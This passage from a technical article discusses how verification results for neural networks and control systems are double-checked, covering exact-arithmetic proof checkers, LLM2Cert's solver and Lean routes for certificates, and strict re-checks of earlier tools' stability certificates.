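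For example, suppose the combined equations at a leaf imply that 0 is at most 1 + 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ − 0.5. The exact value is 0.5, but 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can give −0.5, and the checker would then accept the leaf as contradictory.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes early work on a separate checker with unlimited precision. The checker is written in Imandra, a programming language with built-in tools for proving that programs are correct. Exact arithmetic is slow because the numbers gain digits as the calculation proceeds. For example, multiplying two fractions with ten-digit denominators can produce one with a 20-digit denominator. The checker therefore has several modes that trade reliability against speed, and users need to know which mode produced a result.

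*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) goes further and proves that the core of the checker is sound. The proof has two main steps:

1. It establishes a version of Farkas' lemma for polynomials, which shows that a valid witness rules out any solution to the constraints.
2. It shows that if those constraints have no solution, neither does the original query about the network.

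The paper also provides a procedure that converts Marabou's vectors into the witnesses this lemma needs. The checker would still test the converted witness, so a mistake in the conversion should do little harm, and the converter needs no more trust than the learner does.

The checker is a much smaller program to trust than a complete verifier, but users still have to trust Imandra, the hardware, and the code that reads the network and the specification. If the verifier simplifies the network before starting the proof, they also have to trust that simplification, unless the proof record covers it.

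A formally verified program can still give a false guarantee about a running system. Murray's attack on a verified certifier succeeded because the certifier was proved correct for exact arithmetic, but the networks rounded their outputs when they ran.

### Two routes to the same certificate

LLM2Cert allows a comparison between solvers and a proof checker. After its language model proposes a certificate, a program derives the conditions to prove and keeps them fixed in later attempts.

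LLM2Cert's 81 accepted certificates depended on 296 conditions. Solvers settled 253 of these with an UNSAT answer, and Lean checked proofs of the other 43. LLM2Cert could not encode three of those 43 for a solver. These three required a Lyapunov function to grow without limit in every direction, which is needed to claim convergence from every starting point.

For a Lean proof, the model may write only the proof, and an audit rejects placeholders and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The 253 solver answers have no comparable record, so each depends on the solver being correct.

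Cao and colleagues then froze the 81 certificates and tried to verify all of them with solvers alone and again with Lean alone. Their totals imply the following split:

| Which route verified every condition | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Solvers alone and Lean alone | 43 |
| Solvers alone, but not Lean alone | 16 |
| Lean alone, but not solvers alone | 21 |
| Neither alone, only a mixture of the two | 1 |

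Forty-three of the certificates were confirmed by both the solvers and Lean. This is good evidence that they are valid, because solvers search for a counterexample while Lean checks a chain of deductions, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the other. When only one route verified a certificate, the other left it unresolved but did not refute it. The Lean route was much slower, averaging 579 seconds per verified certificate against 3.7 for the solvers.

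People can check some of the Lean proofs by hand as well. In the example with the unsafe disc, the barrier function is 1 − x₁² − x₂². The condition that the solvers left open requires it to increase wherever it equals 0, which is on the circle of radius 1. With the proposed controller, the rate of increase is the sum of three parts:

- 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²). On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so this is at least x₁² + x₂², which equals 1.
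- (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂. The factor in brackets lies between −1.4 and −1.2, and x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so this is at least −0.7.
- 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂². This is never negative.

The total is at least 0.3, so the condition holds. The proof needs to know only that a cosine is never below −1.

### Stability claims without the excluded ball

Many earlier stability results excluded a small ball around the equilibrium. Cao and colleagues included some of these systems in their benchmark, DynaCertBench, and restored the full claim, including the ball. Of the 21 stability problems they took from the literature, 17 had originally excluded a ball, with radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Four of the eight region-of-attraction problems from the literature had also excluded one, including a pendulum problem with a radius of 0.4.

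The published totals give a lower bound on how many of these full claims LLM2Cert proved. It verified 21 of the benchmark's 26 stability problems, five of which were modified or new. At most five of the 17 failed, so at least 12 now have a proof that covers the equilibrium. For regions of attraction, it verified 8 of 12 problems. The four failures could be the four problems that had excluded a ball, so the totals don't guarantee a proof for any of those four.

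These successes confirm that the systems are stable, but not that the earlier certificates are valid. LLM2Cert proposed its own certificate for each system, and the original one could still fail inside the excluded ball.

A failure to find a proof doesn't refute the earlier result. Of LLM2Cert's 24 unresolved problems, 10 ended because a call to the Lean agent timed out or the overall time limit expired, and in 6 the model never produced a usable candidate. The benchmark also includes a polynomial system, from a 2026 paper by Liu and Fitzsimmons, that converges from every starting point but has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so many tools could never find its proven solution.

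#### A controller with the wrong equilibrium

One full claim turned out to be false. It concerns the path-following vehicle from *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*. The equations are

dx₁/dt = sin x₂ and dx₂/dt = u − cos x₂/(1 − x₁),

where u is the controller's command. At the origin, the first rate is 0 and the second is u − 1, so the origin is an equilibrium only if the controller outputs exactly 1 there. Cao and colleagues report that the original controller does not make the origin an equilibrium.

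A trajectory of this system can converge only to an equilibrium. The origin is not an equilibrium under that controller, so no trajectory can converge to it. The solver could not detect this because the original check covered only states at distances between 0.1 and 0.8 from the origin.

The original result claimed only the weaker property that allows for the excluded ball, and that claim may well be true. The controller could have an equilibrium very close to the origin, where the vehicle would settle. So the case doesn't refute the published claim, but it shows that an excluded ball can hide that the stronger claim is false. Cao and colleagues changed the task to finding a controller that outputs 1 at the origin.

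They also had to restate a problem about three coupled machines, each with an angle and a speed. If all three angles are equal and all the speeds are zero, nothing moves. When the six variables are independent, these equilibria form a line through the origin, and a system that starts at any other point on that line never converges to the origin, however close it starts. The source paper avoids this by measuring the angles so that they add up to 0. Someone who copied the six equations without that condition would be trying to prove a false claim.

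### Re-checks under strict conditions

Cao and colleagues also ran earlier tools on their benchmark and rechecked the resulting certificates without the tools' usual relaxations, such as an excluded ball or a numerical tolerance. These certificates came from the new runs, not from the original papers.

| Tool | How it verifies | Accepted under its own conditions | Still accepted under strict conditions |
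|---|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL 2.0 | Solver | 8 | 5 |
| A 2025 method for neural barrier functions | Bound propagation | 4 | 4 |
| A 2025 method that searches for formulas with reinforcement learning | Solver | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF | Sums of squares | 7 | 3 |

The tools verified 19 distinct systems under their own conditions, and 11 of these passed the independent re-check. For four of the other eight, the re-check returned δ-sat. This result is common when a stability check includes the equilibrium, and it is little evidence that the certificates were wrong.

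The remaining four certificates, those from SynNLF, depend on how a computer checks sums of squares. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as x² − 2xy + y² = (x − y)², can't be negative. To prove that V never increases, a tool can try to write the negative of V's rate of change as a sum of squares. It looks for a symmetric matrix that reproduces the polynomial and has no negative eigenvalue.

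Solvers for this task usually work in floating-point arithmetic and accept small errors, which can let a false claim through. For example, the matrix of the polynomial x² − 2xy + 0.999999y² has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 0.999999), and its smallest eigenvalue is about −0.0000005. A solver with a tolerance of one in a million would treat that eigenvalue as zero and accept the polynomial as never negative, even though it equals −1 at x = y = 1,000. A check with exact fractions would reject the matrix because its determinant is −0.000001.

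An exact check can also reject a true claim. For (x − y)², a numerical solver might return 0.9999999 where the matrix should contain 1. The matrix no longer reproduces the polynomial and has a slightly negative eigenvalue. A good re-check would first try replacing the entries with nearby simple fractions, which would recover the correct matrix here.

SynNLF uses the numerical solver MOSEK, and its published code applies an offset of 0.0005 to the condition on the certificate's rate of change. If the offset loosens that condition, a function that increases slightly near an equilibrium could pass. In the earlier unstable system, dx/dt = 0.0001x − x³, the function V = x² never rises faster than 0.000000005, so it would easily pass the loosened condition.

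The four certificates that failed may still be correct. Cao and colleagues treat numerical results of this kind as inconclusive. They repeated the check with sum-of-squares methods under stricter conditions, and this check did not look for a trajectory that violates the claim. Seven certificates are also too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, four failures out of seven would fit any true rate between about 18% and 90%.

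Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Devadze, Magron and Streif that verifies exact sum-of-squares Lyapunov certificates in the proof assistant Minlog. Such a check rules out rounding errors in the proof, but not in the controller when it runs.

### What two checks have in common

A second check can expose only errors in the work it redoes, because any mistakes in what it reuses from the first check carry over.

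| Second check | Done afresh | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a counterexample | One run of the system | Specification, model |
| Another verifier that uses the same library | Search | Bounds, specification, model |
| Proof checker inside the verifier | Arithmetic at each leaf | Encoding, model and possibly code |
| Separate checker with exact arithmetic | Arithmetic at each leaf, with different code | Encoding, specification, model |
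| Lean proof of the same conditions | The whole argument for each condition | Conditions, model |
| New encoding written from the original description | Encoding and everything after it | The description itself |

The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, which caused α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce the same ten false proofs, falls in the second row. A proof checker with its own rule for average pooling might have caught it. But if the checker had received the layer with the stride already wrong, it would have accepted a correct proof about the wrong network.

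The example of Isac and colleagues shows how easily an encoding can go wrong. Besides the constraints given above, their printed query limits b₁ to between −0.5 and 0.5. But b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 for every permitted input, so no input satisfies the query, regardless of its constraints on the output.

This looks like a slip in an illustration, and it doesn't affect the result there because none of the three contradictions needs those limits. But suppose someone used the same constraints to check the claim that the output is never 0, which is false because the true output is 0 for every permitted input. The contradiction between b₁ ≥ 1 and b₁ ≤ 0.5 would still give a valid Farkas certificate, and a flawless checker would accept the claim.

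The agreement between solvers and Lean in LLM2Cert has a similar limit, because both received conditions from the same program, which started from equations that people had copied from other papers. The Lean proofs that the conditions imply the desired property rule out a missing strict inequality, but not a wrong sign in the equations of a pendulum.

Writing the encoding a second time from the original description is slower, but it can find errors that no proof checker can. Two people who work separately can easily compare their versions by evaluating both at a few thousand random states. If one version adds the controller's command and the other subtracts it, the results will differ at almost any state. This comparison doesn't help if both people misread the description in the same way, or if the description is wrong.

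None of these checks, except a run on the real machine, can detect that the model is wrong. For the earlier controller that updates its command once a second, Lean could verify in a few lines that V = x² falls at every step of the Euler model, and every solver would confirm it, even though the real system diverges. Simulating the original equations with the command held constant between updates would reveal the divergence within a few steps.
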